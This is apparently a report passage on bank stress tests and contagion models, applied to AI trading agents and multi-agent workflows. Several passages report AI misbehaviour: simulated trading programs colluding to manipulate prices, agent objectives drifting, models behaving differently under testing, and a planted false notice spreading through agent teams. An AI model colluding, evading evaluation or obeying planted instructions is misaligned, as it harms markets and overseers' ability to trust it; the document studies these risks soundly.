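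The Canadians also ran a severe scenario from 2014 through a commercial model that estimates credit ratings from share prices and debts. In their own framework, the six largest banks had enough capital to withstand credit losses and runs. The commercial model lowered all six to below investment grade, a level at which many investors refuse to lend. Both results could be right, since lenders may want a bank to have more capital than its supervisor requires.

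### The failure before 2008

The most serious criticism of stress tests is that they missed the financial crisis. In August 2008 the IMF wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within two months. Borio and colleagues knew of no system-wide stress test that had detected the growing danger before the crisis. They argue that the tests made matters worse by giving policymakers a false sense of security.

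They begin with the scenarios. Most tests estimate the damage from a deep recession, but in a sample of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, output generally contracted sharply only after the crisis had begun. An ordinary shock is enough to cause a collapse in a fragile system, but the models had weak feedback effects or none, so they produced serious losses only if the analyst assumed an enormous shock. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, likewise found that most scenarios based on past data were too mild unless the economy was already weak.

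A stress test run in a boom also starts from misleading data. Profits are high, defaults are rare and market prices signal little risk, so banks look strongest when they are most vulnerable. People resist bad news at such times, too. Before the crisis, the gap between two key short-term interest rates was usually 10 to 15 basis points, and it later rose above 300. Borio and colleagues doubt that anyone would have taken a pre-crisis test seriously if it had assumed a gap that wide.

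The researchers demonstrated the problem with new products by reconstructing a test that a bank might have run in February 2007 on securities backed by loans. Banks often treated these securities like corporate bonds with the same rating, so the researchers did too. They assumed the worst corporate default rates ever recorded, roughly those of the Great Depression. For bonds that did not default, they assumed a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell further in every rating category except the highest.

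Their more specific criticism of contagion modules is that a crisis resembles a tsunami that hits everyone, rather than a row of dominoes. They think common exposures and indiscriminate withdrawals cause most of the damage. They also doubt that a central bank could learn much by asking firms how they would react and feeding the answers back to them, because firms have reasons to misreport and their models are flawed.

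Later simulations by the ECB and the IMF support the first point, since common shocks mattered more in them than single failures did. The second point looks too pessimistic given what the Bank of England learned about repo, although the Bank did not manage to turn firms' answers into reliable prices.

Borio and colleagues also partly defend stress tests, arguing that they work better once a crisis has begun. By then the weak spots are visible, so scenarios are easier to choose, and bankers are frightened enough to cooperate. The leading example is the American test of 2009, which found that ten of the 19 largest banks needed about $75 billion of extra capital. The government had promised to provide capital if investors would not. Borio and colleagues consider such a backstop essential, because a test that reveals a shortfall nobody can fill may start a panic.

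This defence applies mainly to first-round losses. They write that a contagion module can help in a crisis only if data on links between banks are very detailed and available in real time. Quarterly indices such as CoMap's are too infrequent to help during a bank run.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. Signature Bank in New York followed two days later. On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, although Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. These failures are a fair check on the claims about early warning and crisis management, because they came after more than a decade of improvements to stress tests.

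The American tests again failed to give early warning. The Federal Reserve had not yet included Silicon Valley Bank in its supervisory test, and interest rates fell in its main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, while the bank's losses came from rising rates. A suitable scenario was easy to imagine, since Switzerland's supervisor was already testing domestic banks against a rapid rise in rates by 2017. In the Basel Committee's survey, 55% of authorities stress-tested bonds that banks intended to hold to maturity. A bank might have to sell these bonds if depositors withdrew their money, according to the survey report.

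No one needed a network model to see the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. Its published accounts showed that, at the end of 2022, it had losses on bonds that were nearly as large as its equity and had not been deducted from it.

A module based on loans between banks would probably have shown almost no contagion from Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Depositors left other banks because those banks also had large uninsured deposits and unrecorded losses on bonds. RAMSI made a crude attempt to capture this channel in 2009 by giving banks points for resembling a troubled bank, but most later models in the table left the channel out. American researchers for the Basel Committee's 2015 paper had also noticed a warning sign. The banks most at risk of losing their investment-grade rating in a stress scenario had some of the highest shares of short-term funding, yet those banks had assumed that none of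 it would leave.

The episode gives little support to the claim about crisis management. On 12 March the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offered to lend against bonds at face value. They had a weekend to decide, whereas the 2009 test had taken about three months. A stress test can guide the slow rebuilding of capital after a crisis begins, but in a run that lasts hours it helps only if the authorities have prepared the model and data beforehand.

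### Why the contagion losses are small

Most of the losses in the table are small. That could mean that banks are safe, that the models leave out important channels, or that the scenarios are too mild. The cases contain enough comparisons to partly separate these explanations.

One approach is to run the same model on data from a time of known danger, as the Bank of England did with its solvency contagion model. The fall in modelled losses after 2008 is good evidence that direct lending among large British banks became safer, but it is not evidence about other channels of contagion.

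Modelers can look for missing channels by adding one and seeing whether losses change. When ECB researchers added investment funds to an early version of their system-wide model, banks' losses grew considerably. According to Borsos and colleagues, many central bank studies of contagion between banks still model only one channel. Missing channels are therefore a likely reason for many of the small figures, and March 2023 showed that a missing channel can be the one that matters.

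Most of the scenarios assume a deep recession or a market crash, but they may still be too mild to activate a module that does nothing until a bank fails, as in RAMSI's 2011 test.

A reverse stress test would be more informative. The analyst increases the shock until the system breaks and reports how large it had to be. A supervisor would learn considerably more from finding that contagion begins once every bank has lost half of its spare capital than from finding that contagion in this year's scenario was negligible. Borio and colleagues recommended running such tests on whole financial systems, partly as a check on the model, which is probably wrong if only an absurdly large shock breaks the system. As of 2012, they knew of no authority that had done so. By 2016, two thirds of the banks in the Basel Committee's survey ran reverse stress tests on themselves, and Turkey's regulator had begun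 to use them too.

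## Central banks' own tests of AI agents in markets

The Bank of England's exercise with market participants relied on people at about 50 firms to explain what they would do in a crisis. If a firm leaves such decisions to an AI agent, its staff may not know what the agent would do. But a supervisor could run the agent itself through the scenario a thousand times. By April 2026 the Bank was working with other central banks on simulations of this kind.

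### The Bank of England's concerns

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether firms' growing use of AI models could harm financial stability. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets so far, but that herding, where many traders buy or sell the same things at the same time, was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

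The Treasury Committee later recommended stress tests specifically for AI and accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, disagreed in a letter of 1 April 2026 (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She wrote that the Bank was already studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, so that its stress tests would cover a wide range of outcomes. Separately, it was developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd and make a crisis worse. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, reported that after Parliament published the letter, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank qualified praise and criticised the Treasury for moving too slowly on AI and cloud suppliers.

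In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from those their owners set. Breeden therefore wanted authorities to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models competently. Breeden suggested that simulations could also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives or adding a market-wide kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

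*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks after Hall's warning, the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cited recent incidents to illustrate how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

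The Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, and that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). In the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers gave the instructions themselves, and agents that watch the news and move their owners' savings could probably drain a bank even faster.

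### How much autonomy agents have now

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 financial firms about AI and published the results in October 2026. The detailed questions about agents went into a longer version that 105 of the firms completed. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those firms, which could report more than one type of agent:

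| What the agents may do | Share of firms using them |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Human traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expected to keep their jobs for some time, partly because an agent might go rogue.

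These figures support the Bank's view that the danger is still small, but they are a poor measure of how much agents could affect trading. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, but one large fund with an autonomous agent could matter more than dozens of small firms. The firms also reported on their own systems, and only regulated firms took part. The Bank learns about other firms through ad hoc rounds of meetings with market participants.

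The survey gives stronger evidence of a common exposure. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of the firms' reported relationships with cloud and computing providers. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, 凤凰网 reported. Two firms that rent computers from the same company may still use different AI models, so the 79% is better evidence of how many firms one outage could hit than of how many agents would trade alike.

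### AI in the Bank's other tests

So far, the Bank has included AI in its system-wide exercises as a source of shocks rather than as a market participant. In the scenario for private markets, the value of AI companies falls and AI development stalls. According to unnamed sources in the Claims Journal article, AI is one option for the exercise after that, but the Bank had not decided by October 2026. The sources did not specify whether such a test would cover trading agents, cyberattacks or a fall in AI share prices, and each would need a different design. A fall in share prices fits the existing method, because firms can calculate their losses and describe their response. A test of trading agents would have to establish how the agents themselves respond.

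The Bank also tests whether firms can keep services going through a cyberattack or a technical failure. In the April letter, Breeden wrote that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in these tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. By June, Breeden wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before and to improve their tools for testing its effects. Disruption can also start without an attack. AI is finding many software flaws that firms must patch quickly, and patching can cause failures, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

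These operational tests are the closest match to the shared suppliers in the survey. A firm can assume that its supplier's model has stopped working and check whether it can manage without it, so nobody has to predict what an agent will decide. Herding is harder to test because it happens while the agents are working.

### Project Logos

The Bank's main attempt to study herding is Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, and two centres of the Innovation Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, act as portfolio managers. Other managers follow fixed rules, like the funds in the ECB's model of banks, funds and insurers. The researchers will compare, under controlled conditions, how the two kinds of manager divide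 money among investments.

The rule-based managers serve as a baseline. If share prices drop and both kinds of manager sell, the cause may be something they share, such as a limit on risk. If only the language models sell together, the researchers can look for the cause in the models or their instructions. They plan to study how the models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make them more or less likely to make the same decisions. The BIS's *Project Logos* poster also lists the aims of examining whether the models amplify a crisis and trying out ways to influence their behaviour.

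Modellers who use a language model do not have to specify a behavioural rule, which removes one of the main weaknesses of earlier contagion models but makes the results harder to explain. When a bank failed in RAMSI, an analyst could trace the failure to a particular fall in house prices. A language model can give a reason for selling, but that reason may not be what produced the decision. It may also make a different decision when given the same information again, so researchers have to repeat each run many times and study the range of results.

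In June 2026 BIS listed Logos as ongoing and had published no results on its project page. Business Quarter still described the project as current work in late November. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report, including ways of measuring AI behaviour. Logos covers only portfolio managers, so even good results would not directly show how agents would behave as market makers or as managers of people's bank deposits.

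### Why correlation matters

Such a simulation has to measure how much the agents tend to sell together. Suppose that 100 funds each use an agent that sells on one bad day in ten. If the agents decide independently, about ten funds sell on a typical bad day, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one bad day in a thousand. If the agents all react identically, all 100 funds sell on one bad day in ten and none sell on the others. A test of any single agent would show a 10% chance of selling in both cases.

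Most real markets would fall somewhere in between. The number of sellers then varies around its average of ten by

standard deviation = √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*])

where *N* is the number of funds, *p* is each fund's chance of selling and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. With no correlation, the standard deviation is 3 funds. With a correlation of just 0.1, it is about 10. Having more funds hardly helps. With 1,000 funds of a tenth the size and the same correlation, total sales would vary by almost as much.

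A correlation that looks negligible between any two agents can therefore be dangerous in a market with as little spare capacity as the gilt market had in the Bank's exercise. A contagion module that included AI agents would need an estimate of *ρ* in a crisis, which may differ from its value in calm markets.

### Experiments with simulated traders

Existing experiments suggest that language models do not automatically copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) had language models repeat a classic laboratory experiment on herding. Participants in this type of experiment trade one after another. Each receives a private hint about an asset's value and can also see what earlier participants did. Herding means ignoring the hint and copying the others.

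The models made more rational decisions than the human participants, relying mostly on their own hints. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when copying others was the most profitable choice. The result on herding, which matters most to a central bank, therefore depended on the instructions.

The experiment gives participants different private information, so its result is less reassuring for real markets, where thousands of agents may read the same news report within a second. If those agents share a model and interpret the report in the same way, they will sell together, even though each relies on its own analysis rather than copying the others.

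Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania found a different danger when they simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could gradually come to manipulate prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's trades (凤凰网). This is the kind of collusion Hall warned about.

The two dangers require different tests. A supervisor can check whether agents interpret news alike by giving each one the same report separately and comparing the answers, which is quick and cheap. Wharton-style collusion appears only when agents trade with each other for a long time, so testing for it requires a simulated market. A simulated market is also needed to study a price fall that starts with a common reaction and then triggers further sales, because the later sales depend on the earlier ones.

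### Would deployed agents behave the same way?

The first obstacle to these tests is that a central bank partly chooses the result when it writes the agents' prompts itself. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market in which language models acted as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The models kept to the strategies in their prompts, and the market produced bubbles and other features of real markets. Lopez-Lira also argued that prompts can make agents' behaviour correlated.

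Real firms would give their agents private data, their own software tools and detailed limits on what they may buy. This could make the agents more varied than those in a simulation. It could also make them more alike, since the Bank found in its exercise that many firms already set their risk limits in similar ways. Researchers can partly address this problem by varying the prompts, data and limits widely. If agents built on one model still sell together, the result will probably apply outside the simulation too. But if a small change of wording makes the herding disappear, a supervisor should not treat the result as strong evidence that real agents would herd or that they wouldn't.

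A simulation without human approval would probably exaggerate the speed of a crash, because a person who must approve each large sale slows selling and may refuse. Among the surveyed firms, agents with conditional autonomy were much more common than agents with broad autonomy. But people who approve hundreds of requests an hour may stop checking them, and Breeden doubts that a human can realistically approve everything agents do.

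The Bank's finding about gilts was out of date within about a year, but the results of a test of AI agents could be out of date overnight if a supplier replaces the model behind them. If many firms use that supplier, the update would also change all their agents at once, which no survey of the firms' separate plans would reveal. Tests would have to be quick enough to repeat after every major update, which gives simulations a large advantage over an exercise that takes 17 months.

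Agents may also detect that they are being tested. In the June speech, Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. People may also answer a central bank's questionnaire differently from how they would act, but a supervisor can at least ask a bank and its client about the same loan and compare their answers. The natural check for agents is to compare their simulated decisions with real ones. The ECB's early predictions of fund withdrawals looked much less convincing after such a comparison.

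Researchers have little real autonomous trading to compare their simulations with yet, but most of the surveyed firms already use agents to support human decisions. Before letting any agent trade, a firm whose agents advise on investments could record what they recommend on a volatile day, then give the simulated agents the same information and see whether they reach the same conclusions. The comparison would still miss how agents react to one another's trades, so researchers should be more confident about which features of an agent increase herding than about how far prices would fall.

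## Applying the network calculation to AI agents

Project Logos simulates AI agents that react to the same market, but many agents affect one another more directly. An agent that manages a software project may give parts of the job to other agents and assemble what they return, and a shop's purchasing agent may deal with a supplier's sales agent. Mistakes can spread through these links much as losses spread through interbank loans, so a contagion module might be able to trace the mistakes.

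*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes the general case for studying AI agents as a network. An AI system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm in combination with others. Central banks looked beyond single banks for the same reason. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than human ones, because software is easy to copy, acts quickly and can interact with many kinds of partner.

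Other researchers borrow directly from finance. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) draws on the interbank literature, including DebtRank, to model how the compromise of an AI vendor would spread through the banking system. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, translate the quantities in a bank's credit-loss calculation into quantities for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. Their numbers are illustrative, so their paper is more useful for showing which parts of the translation work than for measuring risk.

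### The parts of the module

| Part of a contagion module | Nearest counterpart among AI agents | Workable? |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | One agent in a workflow, or the firm that runs it | Yes, once the analyst chooses |
| Exposure | Work that an agent takes from another without checking it independently | In a fixed workflow, but hardly elsewhere |
| Loss given default | Share of bad inputs that an agent accepts and passes on | Yes, and testers can measure it |
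| Shock | A false input, an outage or a faulty model update | Yes |
| Failure threshold | An error rate at which others should stop relying on the agent | Clear for outages, arbitrary for errors |
| Capital | Checks, spending limits and ways to undo an action | No |

A bank has a legal identity and a balance sheet, whereas an operator can start a hundred copies of an agent and delete them within hours. To analyze financial losses, the natural unit of analysis is the firm that has to pay. For the spread of errors, it is each role in the workflow, since copies with the same model and instructions will mostly make the same mistakes.

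Nagaraj and Lee measure an agent's exposure by its reach, which is the records, accounts or money that its permissions let it access. Unused permissions count too, much as a bank's promise to lend counts before the customer borrows. Reach describes the harm an agent could do to the outside world, but to calculate contagion, an analyst also needs to know how much each agent relies on each of the others. Message logs can show this if the workflow is fixed.

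Loss given default, which nobody knows for banks, has a counterpart in AI agents that is fairly easy to measure. A tester can feed an agent known errors and count how many it accepts. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found that estimates of how agents respond to errors became fairly stable after about 100 measurements per agent.

Nagaraj and Lee use a different counterpart, which measures how much harm remains after attempts to undo it:

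severity = size of the harm × (1 − chance of detecting it in time × chance of undoing it once detected)

If a mistake would cost 100, and a firm detects 80% of such mistakes in time and can undo half of those, the expected severity is 60. Expected severity is the better measure of damage to customers, but the acceptance rate determines how far an error spreads. Nagaraj and Lee also warn against estimating each factor separately and multiplying the averages, because a single attack can at once make harmful actions more likely, slow down detection and widen an agent's reach. In their illustration, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

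It is rarely clear when an agent has failed. A bank that cannot pay its debts has visibly failed, but an agent that has accepted a false claim usually keeps working, and its output looks normal. Distress contagion is therefore a closer model than the domino algorithm, except for outages.

Bank capital has no real counterpart for AI agents, for reasons Nagaraj and Lee set out in detail. The harms agents cause come in different units, so there is no agreed way to offset leaked records against lost money. The protections are not interchangeable, because having plenty of human reviewers does not enable a firm to reverse a payment. Some harms are also permanent, whereas a bank can make up a financial loss later.

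A bank's losses also accumulate. In the four-bank example, C fails because its losses on A and B together use up its capital. By contrast, a software check is no weaker after catching an error, but human reviewers can fall behind. An analyst therefore cannot simply add up the errors that have reached an agent and compare the total with a buffer.

### Errors that multiply

The four banks owe one another 21 in total, so the losses they pass on cannot exceed 21. The harm from a false statement or a malicious instruction has no such limit, because an agent that passes it to three others still has it, and each of the three can do as much harm with it as the first.

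The arithmetic is therefore closer to that of an epidemic. Its central quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further agents to which each affected agent spreads the error:

branching ratio = number of agents that receive its work × share of errors they accept

If the ratio is below 1, the error dies out. Above 1, it can reach a large part of the network. For a large network with random links, Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result from the study of epidemics, in which the affected share *S* solves

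*S* = 1 − e<sup>−*βS*</sup>

where *β* is the branching ratio. At a ratio of 1.2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of the agents. Dividing the network into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 3%.

An audit that examines only one kind of link can miss the danger. Suppose that shared tools and passwords give a ratio of 0.8, and ordinary messages between agents add 0.4. A security team that checked only the tools and passwords would think the network was safe, although the total of 1.2 is above the threshold. Adding the two ratios assumes that an agent misled by a message can then spread the problem by both routes. If it can only send misleading messages, the network in this example stays below the threshold, as Nagaraj and Lee's alternative version of the model implies.

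Averaging over different kinds of error can hide the danger too. Suppose each agent passes its work to three others and catches 70% of bad inputs. Each error then causes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 more, so errors die out. Now suppose that all the agents run on one model, and that 10% of errors are of a kind this model never catches. For the overall rate to remain 70%, the agents must catch about 78% of the other errors. Those shrink by a third at each step, while the blind-spot errors triple. Starting from 100 errors, the numbers are:

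| Step | Forecast from the average | Blind-spot errors | Other errors | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | 81 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| 3 | 73 | 270 | 27 | 297 |
| 4 | 66 | 810 | 18 | 828 |
| 5 | 59 | 2,430 | 12 | 2,442 |

Each blind-spot error has become 243 after five steps, though in a real network the growth would slow once most agents already had the error. After one step, however, the actual total is exactly the total predicted from the average, so a test that follows errors for only one step would not reveal the problem. Testers need to follow planted errors through several steps and report the catch rate separately for each kind of error.

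Adding a second model that catches most of the blind-spot errors may not stop them from spreading. If the agents at every other step run on a model that catches 70% of these errors, the errors still multiply by 2.7 every two steps. The second model would have to catch more than 89% of them for the errors to die out.

### Experiments with real models

Published experiments have conflicting results on whether errors grow as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer ten factual questions about each. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so no single step would have looked alarming. Some of the loss was probably detail dropped to suit the style, and current models are far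 more capable.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found mostly the opposite with newer models. They ran 500 chains of agents that used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed many unsupported claims but lost some correct facts. One likely reason for the better result is that every agent received the original question as well as the earlier answers, whereas in the rewriting experiment each new version was based on the last.

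Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying results in *From Spark to Fire*. They tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

In the two frameworks where one central agent directs the others, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Xie and colleagues also found that one round of work was already contaminated when they intervened at the second step, compared with about four rounds when they intervened at the sixth.

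They then added a layer of software that splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It can block false claims and check uncertain ones against outside evidence. The layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

The near-universal spread probably overstates the danger from ordinary mistakes. Developers design agents to follow instructions, and a reviewer has little reason to doubt an official-looking notice. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in at most 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task. An acceptance rate measured with one source of error may therefore be badly wrong for another.

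Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied the number of links. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, and gave one of them a false claim:

| Links per agent | Agents that adopted the claim directly from the first | Share of exposed agents that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

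The constant 33% results from the experiment's design. Niu and colleagues told each agent how reliable its own information and the other agent's report were, and the model followed the more reliable source every time. Only two of the six agents had information less reliable than the report, so at most those two could adopt the claim. In the runs that continued to the end, the claim reached a third of the other agents on average with four links, and no more with five. A branching ratio above 1 therefore indicates that an error may spread, but is a poor predictor of how far it will spread.

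Niu and colleagues also show that cutting links has a drawback, because agents need some links to correct one another. If each agent is right 65% of the time on its own, an agent that decides by majority vote needs independent answers from 16 others to be right 90% of the time. Extra links spread more errors only if each link carries as much communication as before. In their model, an agent that divides a fixed amount of communication among more partners has the same branching ratio as one with fewer partners.

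The method of Yu and colleagues is the closest thing to a contagion module for agents. They measure how each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, and combine these measurements along the workflow to predict the effect on the final answer. A bank model combines loss given default with an exposure matrix in much the same way. Yu and colleagues tested the method on three of Alibaba's Qwen models and six workflows, including chains, debates and votes.

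The predicted ranking of how strongly errors would affect the final output had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. The network calculation was less reliable for the size of the effects, a weakness it shares with many interbank models. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent. Accounting for the network gave the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. These results are good evidence that a network calculation can be useful for agents, although the researchers knew every link in advance.

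### Failing together without a link

Yu and colleagues also compared a shared error with an isolated one. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent that read the common input received the same false information, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. In the worst case they describe, a workflow in which the agents exchange answers freely, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%. The largest model was initially the most accurate, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points.

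A common exposure therefore did far more damage than contagion from a single agent. However, the experiment tested a shared input and did not compare teams that share a model with teams that do not.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the danger of a shared model "monoculture collapse". Agents that use the same model can fail on the same inputs, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. A firm that uses a second copy of a model to check the first may gain little protection.

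Adding more agents also doesn't reduce the risk per agent. Suppose a flaw in the shared model appears on one day in a hundred and each agent loses 100 that day. The average loss is 1 per agent per day. Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives an average loss of 20 per agent across the worst 5% of days, whether a firm runs ten thousand agents or a million. If the flaws were independent across agents, a very large group would lose close to 1 per agent even on its worst days.

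Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk when the harm is irreversible, and that only prevention can, such as removing dangerous permissions or reducing dependence on one model. This follows largely from their assumption that no check can stop an irreversible action in time. The conclusion is too pessimistic where a check can hold back a message or a payment before it takes effect, as the software layer in Xie and colleagues' experiment did with messages.

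*The Innovation Tax* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic coupling" for the ties that AI adoption creates between American banks, apart from their credit and funding links. If two banks rely on the same model but owe each other nothing, an exposure matrix would show no connection between them.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues examine such ties in a policy note based on their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers. They match features of AI with familiar sources of systemic risk. If there are only a few AI providers, each becomes a highly connected part of the financial system that is hard to replace. Institutions that use similar models have common exposures and react similarly to a shock, which is especially dangerous for those with a lot of debt. AI's speed leaves less time to stop a process that has gone wrong.

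They also point out that discovering a flaw in a model can itself do damage. If users suddenly stop trusting the model, they may all abandon the investments it recommended. A calculation that follows false outputs from agent to agent would miss this harm, because it begins when people discover the flaw.

Cecchetti and colleagues recommend adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, using trading halts more widely and possibly making AI providers bear part of the losses. Capital therefore still matters for the firms that run agents, even though the agents have no equivalent of it. But they concede that concentrated providers and uniform models may require changes beyond current bank rules. Their assessment is based on reasoning, and they do not estimate the size of any of these effects.

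Using a variety of models would reduce the common exposure but might not eliminate it. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that agents with different models can still fail together if they all defer to one another more under stress. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether agents do this. Lee's earlier herding experiment with Anne Lundgaard Hansen did not vary the level of stress.

### Links that last for minutes

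RAMSI kept its exposure matrix fixed for three years, a tolerable simplification for banks, but agents can form a link for one task and drop it minutes later. Hammond and colleagues add that agents may come to prefer other AI systems as partners because these respond faster or cost less, and that a developer's update could connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once. Because links can change this quickly, an exposure matrix based on last month's messages might be useless.

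An analyst could map permissions instead, recording which agents can contact or instruct which others. Permissions probably change more slowly than messages. The resulting network would show the worst case, since most agents never use every link available to them.

Another option is to generate many plausible networks, as Hałaj and Kok did for banks. Researchers could use message logs to estimate how likely one type of agent is to call on another, then generate networks from these probabilities and simulate how an error spreads through each. However, the probabilities might change in a crisis. If a popular service failed, for example, many agents might turn to the same substitute, creating a new central point in the network.

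### Which method fits best

For a fixed workflow inside one company, the IMF's network simulation is the best model to adapt. The company would plant an error in each agent in turn, follow it through the workflow, and rank the agents by how much harm they cause and how vulnerable they are. The acceptance rate would replace the loss given default, and the company would need no counterpart to capital. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking would be more reliable than the damage estimates.

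Most of the other methods depend too heavily on balance sheets. The Bank of England's solvency contagion model captures gradual weakening, which suits agents, but it needs a capital figure to calculate a probability of default. RAMSI and the ECB's interbank models also need a capital figure. The ECB's model of banks, funds and insurers covers common exposures, but only through the prices of shared assets, and it requires a rule for how each participant behaves.

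The Bank of England's exercise with market participants is the best fit for agents that belong to different firms and trade, negotiate or use the same services. The testers would give all the agents the same scenario, record what they do, feed the combined result back to them and repeat. They would not need a complete exposure matrix or a behavioural rule for each agent. If several agents ran on one model and reacted alike, the testers would see the common exposure in the results without having to estimate it first. With software agents, they could also run far more rounds than the Bank's two, until the responses settled.

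This kind of system also allows harm to cross from one firm to another, so it matters most for systemic risk. But the exercise would reveal a shared blind spot only if the scenario triggered it, so testers would have to run many different scenarios and plant known errors in some of them.

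## Who could run such tests on AI agents, and with what data

Testing many firms' agents on the same scenario requires an organiser that competing firms will trust with their answers. Bank supervisors had that trust, and much of the data, before they ran any contagion model. Nobody yet has both the trust and the data needed to test AI agents, though financial regulators come closest.

### What bank supervisors started with

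| What a supervisor needs | For banks | For AI agents, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of firms | Every bank needs a licence | Regulators know the financial firms and the large developers, but nobody has a list of agents |
| Power to demand data | Broad | Broad over financial firms, newer over AI developers, weak over other businesses that run agents |
| Common definitions | Capital, exposure, default | No agreed meaning of an agent, a link or a failure |
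| Confidentiality | Long-established rules | Separate rules for each regulator, and none for pooling data from developers and users |
| Timetable | Regular reports and tests | Registers of suppliers, plus reports after serious incidents |
| Tools to act on results | Capital requirements, limits on exposures | Recommendations and fines |

The position for banks is more complicated than the table suggests. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), the economists Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, note that authorities can demand almost any data from financial firms but often cannot share it, sometimes not even between two units of one central bank. In 2008 no authority had an overview of the market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of the crisis.

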